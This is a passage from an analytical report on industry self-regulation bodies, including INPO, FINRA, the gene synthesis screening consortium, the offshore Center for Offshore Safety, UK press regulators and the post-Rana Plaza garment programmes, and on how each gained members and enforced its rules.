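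A Heckman correction addressed selection bias by first estimating which firms were likely to join, then adjusting the share-price results for unmeasured characteristics that make joining more likely. The findings held after this adjustment, which also suggested that the firms most inclined to join were those that lost the most from other companies' accidents. This supports the idea that they joined to protect the industry's reputation. All of these effects are small compared with the ordinary noise in share prices, and the models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation.

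Although non-members shared the protection, the number of participants in King and Lenox's sample grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. This was probably because large chemical companies had enough at stake to gain despite free riders, as Olson's theory predicts, and smaller members wanted the association's other services. A new body independent of any trade association would need another way to attract smaller firms.

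### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from informed outsiders. The industry moved partly in that direction. It responded to Lenox's criticism in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that third parties would verify.

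*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes two surveys of compliance among member plants. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association began sending teams from other companies to review members' procedures, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information. The two surveys' figures measure slightly different things, so they can't show whether the reviews helped, but compliance was plainly still poor.

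The association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors in June 2002. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to obtain certification, which they then had to renew every three years. The change gave researchers a useful test because it applied to all members at once and not to outsiders.

Li and colleagues ran a difference-in-differences analysis on the accident records of 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect of certification, whether they counted all accidents, fatal ones, or those that involved breaches of safety codes. The result was the same when they allowed for self-selection. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

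The study also found that membership itself no longer significantly reduced accidents in this later period. The earlier benefit may have come from the programme's first years, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, or outsiders may have caught up by copying what members did. If outsiders caught up, the gap between members and others disappeared because safety had spread through the industry, and anyone who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the programme had stopped working.

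The results for pollution are no better. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and uses instrumental variables to account for the choice to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues had cited an unpublished version of this research as evidence that certification reduced pollution, so their more hopeful view no longer has that support.

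Certification gave Responsible Care the informed outsiders that King and Lenox wanted. But auditors can establish that a company has a management system without checking whether its emissions are falling, and their reports change a firm's behaviour only if firms that fail are penalised.

### Programmes with expulsion or audits

Trade associations rarely regulate their own members. Nash observes that American associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Researchers therefore have few programmes to compare, and none from an industry with a good reputation.

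Lenox draws on a comparison of four such programmes that he and Nash published in 2003. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms in its industry, while the forest products association, which had removed members for failing to follow its code, did not, as one would expect if a credible threat of expulsion keeps careless firms from joining just for the label. But the comparison covers only four associations, which differed in much more than their willingness to expel members. Causation may also run in the other direction, because an association whose members are mostly clean risks less by threatening to expel the rest.

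The environmental standard ISO 14001 has required outside audits from the start. In their 2005 study, Potoski and Prakash expected audits to catch firms that broke environmental law deliberately, and the standard's management system to help firms that broke it because they didn't know what it required. They found that certified plants complied better with government regulations. Li and colleagues list other favourable results, including lower resource use and less solid waste and wastewater, and note a study in which early adopters improved more than later ones.

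Outside audits are associated with better performance under ISO 14001 but made no visible difference to Responsible Care. The outcomes are partly different, since a plant can obey the law more reliably without reducing its legal emissions. Timing may also matter. A company that applies for ISO 14001 knows it will be audited, so one that does not intend to comply will probably not apply. Responsible Care introduced audits after its members had joined, and they had other reasons to stay in the association. If audits work mainly by discouraging careless firms from joining, adding them later will do much less.

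Studies of a single programme can also reach different conclusions. The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the voluntary 33/50 programme in 1991. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found it cut toxic pollution and others that found no reduction. Participants in Sustainable Slopes, a programme for ski resorts, performed no better than non-participants.

Darnall and Sides (2008) combined the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis and found no overall sign that participants in voluntary environmental programmes improved more than non-participants. The average includes both strict and lax programmes, so a well-enforced programme may still work. It also retains the selection bias of the original studies. If firms with the hardest problems tend to join, and the original researchers did not fully correct for this, combining their results makes the estimate more precise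 but does not remove the bias.

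## Case histories of how safety bodies reached or missed full coverage

Most chemical firms never joined Responsible Care, so studies of it can't show how a safety body wins over the last holdouts. Every US nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Securities dealers also reached nearly full membership, though Congress had to compel the last of them to join. Companies that make DNA to order have claimed about 80% coverage since 2009. The offshore oil industry set up a safety body that expert panels thought was too close to the industry's lobbyists.

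### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to meeting the government's, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had started planning it earlier; INPO's chairman, William Lee, dated the idea to April and May 1979 at a public briefing transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He admitted that the utilities had equated safety with compliance with regulations, and had learned that this was wrong.

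Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the American nuclear industry before the Three Mile Island accident as fragmented, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". After the accident, the utilities united partly because they saw the unsafe ones among them as a threat to all the others. They had good reason to, because the reaction to the accident stopped the industry from expanding for more than three decades, even though the reactor's containment held (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, *Changing Business as Usual*, 2011).

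No law required a utility to join INPO. By the March 1980 briefing, 54 of about 64 eligible utilities had paid their dues, others had promised to, and none had refused. They included private companies, public bodies and cooperatives, and some were still building their first reactor. Each utility paid one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor, at about $39,000 a point. A utility with a single reactor paid about $97,500, and one with four reactors at two sites about $195,000. Small utilities thus paid more per reactor, although INPO made an exception for very small plants. This is the opposite of what Olson's theory that small firms free-ride on large ones would suggest.

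Staying out of INPO could soon have cost a utility far more than the dues. The utilities were also setting up their own insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to pay for replacement electricity after an accident. Cover would start six months after the accident and pay $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second, about $156 million in all. INPO's directors told the regulator that a utility would probably have to take part in INPO to keep this insurance.

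By 2011, NEIL required its policyholders to be active members of INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, but the National Commission reports that NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the cover of one that did. This threat was more believable than most penalties on outsiders because the utilities jointly owned the insurer, so dropping a plant that nobody had inspected would spare them a possible claim.

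The insurance better explains why utilities stayed in INPO than why they joined. The first policies were not due until at least April 1980, after most utilities had paid INPO. They knew the insurance was coming, but fear of another accident was probably the stronger motive in those first months.

### Grades in front of the other chief executives

INPO treated laggards much more firmly than the chemical industry did. By 2011 it was inspecting each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing and writing its report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

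Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president met alone with the chief executives and read out the grade of every site. About 40% of the grades were 1, another 40% to 50% were 2, and 10% to 15% were 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the result to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Better grades also brought lower insurance premiums. In slides for a talk at Stanford, James Ellis, a former president of INPO, attributes the system's success partly to grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates.

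The best-known test of this system was at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters but was not satisfied with the company's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

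The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power. The case is also evidence of how much INPO depended on the regulator. Philadelphia Electric's managers kept their jobs through more than three years of peer pressure, and lost them only after the government had closed the plant and INPO's criticism had become an obstacle to reopening it.

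GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, confirms that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. The NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations at the plants, but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

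Secrecy also kept safety information from the public. In two years the NRC issued about 180 public notices of safety problems, but held back about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended publishing them anyway. INPO's officials replied that distributing their reports more widely would make utilities defensive and less candid. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes how an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader compared leaked INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 with the NRC's public ones. By the group's count, the public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had found.

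By 2011 INPO's members were the 26 utilities that ran all 104 of the country's reactors, at 66 sites, so its coverage was complete. Emergency shutdowns had become much rarer since the 1980s, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen. The National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to estimate, because the regulator had also changed after Three Mile Island and there were no non-member utilities to compare with INPO's members.

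### Securities dealers and the law that ended the choice

Congress began regulating American stock exchanges in 1934, after the crash of 1929, but thousands of securities dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of June 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations that would write rules and discipline members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act in 1939.

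Dealers could stay outside the association, but the Maloney Act let the association forbid its members to offer outside dealers better terms than they offered the general public. If a new share sells to the public at $20 and member dealers can buy it from the underwriters at $19, a member earns $1 on each share it resells. An outsider pays $20 and earns nothing, so it can hardly compete for that part of the business.

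This discount was a far stronger exclusive benefit than a safety label, and most dealers joined. But it was worth little to firms that did not resell new issues, and some dealers stayed outside for decades. From 1964, Congress had the SEC supervise them directly. These firms had chosen a government supervisor over an industry one and paid for it through fees, so they were not free riders in the usual sense. The SEC did, however, have to maintain a second set of rules and inspections for them.

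Congress then required brokers to join. The legislative history in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* (2000) dates the amending act to June 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act. Under the U.S. Code (2017), a broker's registration takes effect only when the broker has joined a registered securities association or, if it trades on a single exchange, that exchange.

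Compulsory membership still left a gap, because some firms still used an exemption to trade for their own accounts across several markets without joining the association. In August 2023 the SEC announced that it was narrowing this exemption (SEC, 2023). NASD had become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The law allows more than one association, but FINRA was the only one registered, so a dealer that disliked its rules had no other association to join.

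The 1983 change also means that a dealer expelled from FINRA generally can't deal with the public, so expulsion removes a risky firm from the market. Expulsion has this effect only because the government enforces it, and that enforcement also makes a mistaken or self-interested expulsion much more damaging.

The SEC had a worse experience with the voluntary programme it began in 2004 for the largest investment banks. The programme left much of the work of assessing risk to the banks themselves. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. Full participation alone would not have made the programme any better at detecting that risk.

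### DNA suppliers and the buyers they turn away

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which build the requested sequence and mail it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Unlike in the nuclear and oil industries, no disaster had happened.

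Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to check ordered sequences against known dangers and to verify who their customers are. The founders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium's own, fuller announcement of the same title invited any company with significant business in the field to join.

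By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, more than four times its original number. In an undated account, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, puts the consortium's share of the world market at about 80%, the same figure the founders gave. The founders' figure was for capacity and NTI's is for sales, so the two aren't strictly comparable, and later writers may have repeated the founders' number. But if both are roughly right, the eighteen new members only kept pace with the growth of the firms outside.

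A supplier that stays out of the consortium loses the reputation that comes with membership but saves the cost of screening. NTI points out that the price of DNA has been falling while the fixed costs of screening an order have not, so screening takes a growing share of what the customer pays. Suppose a check costs $5. It adds 5% to the price of a $100 order, but if the same DNA later sells for $20, it adds 25%, and a competitor that skips it can undercut firms that screen by a margin customers will notice.

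Free software has made part of screening cheaper. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free, open-source screening tools alongside commercial ones. A tool can flag a suspicious sequence, but someone may still have to check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting it.

The consortium can do little about members that screen poorly. Applicants must show that they can screen, but EBRC reports that no retest is required afterwards. A company could pass the test, let its screening lapse and remain a member, and the chance of detection may be close to zero. Members may well still be screening properly, because a company that sold a pathogen's DNA to a terrorist would face ruin whether or not it belonged to a consortium.

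NTI infers that about one order in five goes unscreened, assuming that all members screen and no outsiders do. Some outsiders probably screen, particularly now that the tools are free, so the true share of ordinary orders that go unscreened may be lower. But people who want a dangerous sequence will look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so coverage that is 80% by sales could be much lower by risk.

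Governments have tried to use their own spending to make staying out more expensive. In 2024, the White House science office issued a framework telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. In February 2026, AEI still described screening in the United States as voluntary. It said the consortium accounted for most of the world's capacity, a less specific claim than 80%, and reported that many companies wanted the government to make screening compulsory.

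Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want a mandate, since it would impose the same cost on competitors that undercut them. That doesn't make a mandate a bad idea. But DNA is easy to post, so if only one country had a mandate, buyers elsewhere, and perhaps some at home, could still order from suppliers beyond its reach.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

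On 20 April 2010 a blowout at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, set up the Center for Offshore Safety with other industry groups. The National Commission, which President Obama had appointed to investigate the disaster, also wanted the industry to found a safety institute, but one independent of API.

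API was the industry's chief lobbyist and already wrote many of its technical standards, which the government often turned into regulations. The National Commission reports that API had resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system, although many of the same companies worked under such rules in the North Sea. An industry representative told investigators that API's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters.

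This case illustrates the trade-off between breadth and strictness. API rejected the criticism, saying in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry and that it was developing its own deepwater safety programme.

The National Commission took INPO as its model, and saw three reasons why it might work for oil. Drilling companies had plenty of money, the worst performer could damage all of them, and government inspectors would never match the industry's expertise. It also gave several reasons for doubting that the model would transfer unchanged:

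- Nuclear plants stand at a limited number of fixed sites and use a few known designs. Drilling moves to new places and depths, with changing technology.
- Oil companies range from global corporations to small independents, so they are harder to organise.
- Inspectors on loan from one company might see a competitor's trade secrets.
- Executives feared that joint action on safety could lead to antitrust claims.

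The second of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because Rees found that nuclear utilities were also fragmented before Three Mile Island. A shared disaster can unite firms that previously ignored one another. The worry about trade secrets is harder to answer, because oil companies compete for the same drilling sites and may gain an advantage from better methods. A utility in Ohio, by contrast, lost nothing when an engineer from Arizona studied its control room, since the two had no customers in common. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also compares the two industries' safety problems and notes significant differences between them.

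Federal law did not make membership of the Center a condition of drilling. The seabed belongs to the public, however, and the National Commission pointed out that the government could require companies to take part in a safety institute before drilling there. A new rule in 2010 required operators to have a safety management system, but it applied whether or not they supported an industry body.

Insurance gave outsiders little reason to join either. The largest companies could pay for most accidents themselves. Smaller ones were partly protected by a law that capped liability for many kinds of damage at $75 million, though the cap did not apply to oil removal costs or cases of gross negligence. When Congress considered raising the cap, the small operators said they couldn't afford the higher premiums, and the effort stalled. No insurer could make coverage depend on membership, as NEIL could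 for utilities.

Another body created after the blowout, the Marine Well Containment Company, supplied a service that every operator needed, but operators could get it, or a substitute, without becoming members. Four of the five largest oil companies founded it in July 2010 and committed $1 billion to equipment for capping a blown-out well. Any operator in the Gulf could join, and non-members could buy the service by contract. Many small producers were still worried about the price and looked instead at a cheaper, lower-capacity system from a company called Helix.

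Even a full list of oil companies would not have fully measured the Center's coverage. BP ran the well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the eleven people who died, and Halliburton supplied a type of cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The National Commission therefore wanted members of a new institute to hold their contractors to the same safety rules. It also proposed starting with the most dangerous wells, since there were far too many wells to inspect at once.

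To deal with laggards, it proposed audits by the institute's staff and experts on loan, and suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. A body whose founders included the industry's lobbyist would have struggled to be that strict with the lobbyist's members. Six years after the blowout, the National Academies evidently didn't think the industry had an independent offshore safety organisation with no advocacy role, since they called for one (Oil & Gas Journal, *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, 2016).

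### Why INPO's members stayed together

INPO had several advantages at once, and none of the other three industries had all of them.

| | Nuclear utilities | Securities dealers | DNA suppliers | Offshore oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms to recruit | About 64 in 1980 | Thousands | Dozens, worldwide | Oil companies and their contractors |
| Could customers easily switch to a competitor? | No | Yes | Yes, often abroad | Yes |
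| Who could make membership a condition of doing business? | The insurer, in effect | Congress, which did so in 1983 | Each government, within its borders | The government, through its leases |
| Had an accident already threatened the whole industry? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The second row may be the most important. In 1980 most American utilities had a local monopoly. State commissions set their prices, and the White House had urged those commissions to let utilities recover safety spending promptly. A utility that spent more on training could expect its customers to pay for it, and no neighbouring utility or overseas company could take those customers by spending less. In the eight-firm model's terms, the net cost of following the rules was low, so a modest penalty was enough. A DNA supplier that pays for screening has no similar assurance of recovering the cost, and it can lose customers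 to suppliers that spend less.

The utilities were also unusually dependent on one another, because a meltdown at any plant could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant. Safety across the industry was therefore close to a weakest-link good. Dealers also share a reputation with one another, as do DNA suppliers, but no event had yet put either industry as a whole at risk of closure.

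Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear and financial regulation. They credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk, but argue that some mechanisms can't or shouldn't move from one industry to the other. The cases here support that caution. Having few firms doesn't seem to be enough for full coverage, since five companies claimed 80% of the world's DNA capacity and their consortium still hadn't closed the gap after more than a decade. A disaster isn't enough either, since the oil industry had one and still didn't build the independent body that two expert panels asked for.

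Local monopoly doesn't guarantee success. Electric utilities also opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, and an industry group offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors and took part in INPO, so it belonged to a demanding safety body for one hazard while having only a voluntary plan for another. A plausible reason for the difference is that nobody expected a failed ash dam to close every coal plant in the country.

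Four or five cases can't establish which of INPO's advantages were necessary. INPO had a small membership, monopoly customers, a mutual insurer, a strong regulator and a recent disaster all at once, and no other industry here had all but one of these. INPO is also famous because it appears to have worked. A study of well-known successes will miss bodies that had the same advantages and failed quietly, and we would need those cases to judge how much the advantages help.

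## Case histories of one body replacing another

INPO has overseen the nuclear utilities since 1979, and no other body has replaced it. Other industries have responded to failure by closing their body and founding another, so each firm can decide again whether to join. British newspapers have done this three times since the 1950s. Their failures endanger privacy and reputation rather than life, but publishers can join, stay out or shirk as chemical companies can. In Bangladesh, after fires and collapses at garment factories, foreign clothing companies set up two safety bodies in 2013 and later handed over the work of both.

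### From the Press Council to the Press Complaints Commission

*Press Regulation in the UK*, a briefing paper from the Leveson Inquiry, the judge-led inquiry into the press that began in 2011, dates the first newspaper body to 1953. The Press Council replaced it in 1962 and in the 1970s rejected a proposal for a new written code of practice. By the late 1980s, MPs from several parties were supporting bills on privacy and a right of reply. The government asked a lawyer, Sir David Calcutt, to chair a committee, which reported in June 1990 that the Council was ineffective and not independent enough.

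Calcutt recommended abolishing the Council and giving newspapers 18 months to show that a new body could work. The Home Secretary told Parliament that this was "positively the last chance" for an effective voluntary system, according to an account on the LSE website. If the industry failed, the government would have to regulate it by law.

The publishers' five trade associations quickly created a finance board to collect subscriptions, and the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) opened in January 1991, according to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*. Every significant national newspaper signed up. The PCC had a written code, which a committee of editors drafted, but it had no power to demand documents, fine a newspaper or enforce a ruling that an editor ignored.

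Calcutt reviewed the PCC in January 1993. *Stay of execution* reproduces his verdict that it was not an effective regulator and that the industry had set it up under a code that favoured the industry. He wanted a tribunal with legal powers. The government agreed that the PCC was ineffective but refused to create the tribunal, and refused again in 1995. Publishers could reasonably conclude that they would get another chance even after being told they had a last one.

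### Northern & Shell leaves

Membership of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) was voluntary, and the satirical magazine *Private Eye* never joined. Northern & Shell, which published the *Express* and *Star* newspapers, left for the second time in January 2011 by refusing to pay its subscription. Its executives said they had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. They also resented the PCC chairman, Sir Christopher Meyer, for publicly criticising the editor of the *Daily Express* over its coverage of Madeleine McCann, a British child who had disappeared.

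Meyer had written to the group's owner in 2009 to persuade him to stay, and the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* quotes the letter. He put the subscription at about £167,000 a year. In return, he offered a lower risk of expensive lawsuits, exemptions for journalists from certain regulations, and no government legislation on matters the code covered. The absence of legislation is a public good, so Northern & Shell would still benefit from it without paying as long as enough other publishers stayed. Only members received the protection from lawsuits, but the former *Express* editor complained that it had disappeared because the PCC no longer stopped people from going to court.

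Lord Justice Leveson, who led the inquiry, accepted that the PCC might still technically have had at least 90% coverage, though he didn't explain what the percentage measured. He still called the situation "manifestly unsatisfactory". The editor of the *Star* testified that staff still followed the code. If so, the group was a loner in Lenox's terms, not a free rider, but readers could no longer complain to the PCC about its newspapers.

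Members that stayed could also weaken the PCC by threatening to leave. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired it from 2009 to 2011, testified that three editors had made such threats after rulings against them, though the editors disputed her account. Leveson thought the threats must have influenced the PCC, because losing a major publisher would have badly damaged it. A voluntary body can keep members by treating them leniently, so high coverage may partly reflect weak enforcement.

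The phone-hacking scandal ended the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). Journalists at the *News of the World* had been listening to other people's voicemail messages. The PCC looked into this in 2007 and 2009, mostly by writing to editors, and found no widespread malpractice. In July 2011 the public learned that the targets included a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The newspaper closed within days, the PCC withdrew its 2009 report, and the prime minister called for an entirely new system.

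### Two successors and four newspapers outside both

Membership of a press regulator remained voluntary after the Leveson Inquiry, but politicians tried to make it more attractive. They set up the Press Recognition Panel under a Royal Charter in 2014 to decide which regulators were independent and effective enough to approve. The panel uses 29 criteria, including ones on funding, standards and complaints handling, according to its *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

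Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 contained the incentive to join. In an English court, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. According to the UK Government's *S40 Assessment of Impacts*, section 40 could make a publisher outside any approved regulator pay the other side's costs even if it won, while members of an approved regulator would have protection. The judge could decline to order a winning publisher to pay if that would be unreasonable.

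If each side spends £200,000 on a libel case and the newspaper wins, it normally recovers most of its costs. Under section 40 it could have to pay both sides' costs, a total of £400,000, which is more than twice the annual subscription that Meyer quoted to Northern & Shell. This is a large penalty on outsiders (*t* in the eight-firm model), and it would have fallen most heavily on the newspapers that people sue most often.

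But no government brought section 40 into force. In 2018 ministers decided against it, saying it would ruin publishers. Whitmey (2024), in *Leveson*, argues that they had no evidence for this. When a House of Commons committee debated repeal in 2023, one speaker conceded that the section was not particularly well drafted (Parallel Parliament, *Media Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*, 2023). The *Media Act 2024* then repealed it. Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* quotes Lady Hollins, a peer who wanted Parliament to give newspapers an incentive to join a regulator that would protect the public.

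Most large publishers had meanwhile chosen the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014. IPSO states on its *News & analysis* page that it does not intend to seek recognition under the Charter. Impress is the only approved regulator, and Press Gazette reports that many national newspapers accused it of being too close to the state. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* reported that Impress had 109 member publishers with 193 titles, none of them a major publication.

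*The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Evening Standard* and *The Independent* joined neither body and handle complaints themselves, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026). The *Express*, the PCC's best-known absentee, is now in IPSO. The change of body therefore brought back the *Express* but lost *The Guardian*, which had exposed the hacking, and a count of members before and after would miss this exchange. Cathcart describes how *The Guardian* accepted the PCC without protest in 2008, became one of its leading critics in 2009 and 2010, and then proposed a radically new scheme of its own.

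The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) announced in March 2012 that it would disband, but it continued to handle complaints until the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) took over. IPSO still applies the Editors' Code, which the PCC had also used. IPSO also gained the power to open standards investigations and impose fines, but by June 2026 it had done neither, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026).

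The Panel also found that fewer than 1% of the complaints IPSO recorded in each year from 2023 to 2025 led to an upheld decision at a hearing. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since the total presumably includes complaints outside IPSO's remit and others that the parties settled. The Panel also has an institutional interest in publishers joining a regulator it approves. But the absence of fines doesn't depend on how complaints are counted. Press Gazette reports that IPSO upheld 12 complaints against the *Telegraph* titles in 2025, more than against any other news brand, though it upheld 11 of them only in part.

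### Two bodies after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,138 workers. Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* notes that a fire at another garment factory had killed 120 people months before. Foreign companies that bought clothes from Bangladesh responded by creating two inspection programmes. Their members were the factories' customers, so, unlike a chemical association, they could punish a dangerous plant by taking away its orders.

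H&M, Primark and other mainly European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Members of both promised to stop doing business with manufacturers that refused to comply, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. The Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018) describes a second promise, to keep buying from Bangladesh, which gave factory owners more reason to pay for repairs. BSS's *Accord hands over charge to RMG Sustainability Council* (2020) counts more than 190 companies in the Accord and 28 in the Alliance.

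The progress figures for 2015 come from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Alliance Highlights Remediation Progress, Worker Survey Findings in New Report* (2015), and those for 2017 from NYU Stern (2017). *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) covers the Accord in 2018, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) summarises the Alliance's final report. The 2020 figures come from the launch announcement of the Accord's successor, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council (2020).

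| Date | Programme | Inspections and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Alliance | 662 active factories, more than 500 with a first follow-up inspection, 6 finished |
| Early 2017 | Both | 79 factories finished, about 3.5% of those that had started repairs |
| March 2018 | Accord | 82.8% of 969 factories with inadequate circuit breakers had fixed them |
| December 2018 | Alliance | 93% of faults corrected, 428 factories finished, 178 dropped |
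| June 2020 | Accord | More than 1,200 of over 1,600 factories had completed over 90% of their repairs |

Repairs took much longer than the programmes' founders had planned. Both programmes were five-year commitments, but after four years only 79 factories had passed a final inspection. That number understates what they achieved, because a factory could remove most of its hazards and still fail for one unfinished item. The Accord also found 50 buildings so weak that workers had to leave temporarily, and acting on those findings may have prevented more deaths than all the later paperwork.

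The figures don't show which programme did better, because the Alliance's 93% is a share of faults and the Accord's last figure is a share of factories. The Alliance's rate also covers only the factories that stayed on its list. If the 662 remaining factories had corrected 93% of their faults and the 178 dropped ones had corrected half of theirs, the overall rate would be about 84%, assuming similar numbers of faults at each factory. A dropped factory could stay open by selling to buyers outside both programmes, so its workers might be no safer.

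Just Style reports that the Accord was supervising repairs at some of the factories that also supplied Alliance companies. A factory owner with customers in both programmes couldn't choose the more lenient one, because he would lose orders by failing either. Two press regulators can't put the same pressure on a publisher, because it needs only one of them, or neither.

### Handing factory inspections to a national body

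The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that most member companies planned to monitor factories together through a local organisation, so some apparently did not. The companies intended to require factories to maintain the safety level reached under the Alliance as a condition of doing business with them.

The Accord lasted longer, and its handover was more detailed. In January 2020 its steering committee signed a transition agreement with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the factory owners' trade body. Under the terms listed in Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020), the new Council would keep the Accord's decisions, policies and protocols and continue publishing inspection results. On 1 June the Council took over the Accord office's staff, premises and functions, according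 to the International Accord's *RSC* page.

The change replaced a temporary foreign programme with a permanent national one, and the Council hoped to extend inspections to every garment factory that exports. The change also gave factory owners a third of the board seats, the same share as brands and unions each had. Owners who help run a programme may cooperate more readily, but they also gain a say over inspections of their own buildings.

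Labour groups objected that the Council was voluntary. But the legal agreement between the brands and the unions was separate from the inspection office, and it stayed in force after the handover. The signatories extended it by three months under pressure to negotiate a new binding agreement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2020). The International Accord followed in 2021. Its signatories meet their obligations in Bangladesh by taking part in the Council, so the companies' legal promises are now made under the Accord, while the inspectors belong to the Council.

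The new body kept the earlier commitments, but repairs fell behind schedule. More than 1,000 factories were behind when the Accord left, and The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left* later reported that 1,039 were still not fully safe. This is compatible with the Council's more favourable figure, since a factory can finish 90% of its repairs and still miss its deadline on the rest. A labour activist told the newspaper that the Council had inspected too few factories during the pandemic. BGMEA replied that the industry had "zero tolerance for backsliding", but accepted that certification might be slower than expected. The pandemic began just before the handover, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the new body caused.

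### Replacement, merger, coexistence and splitting

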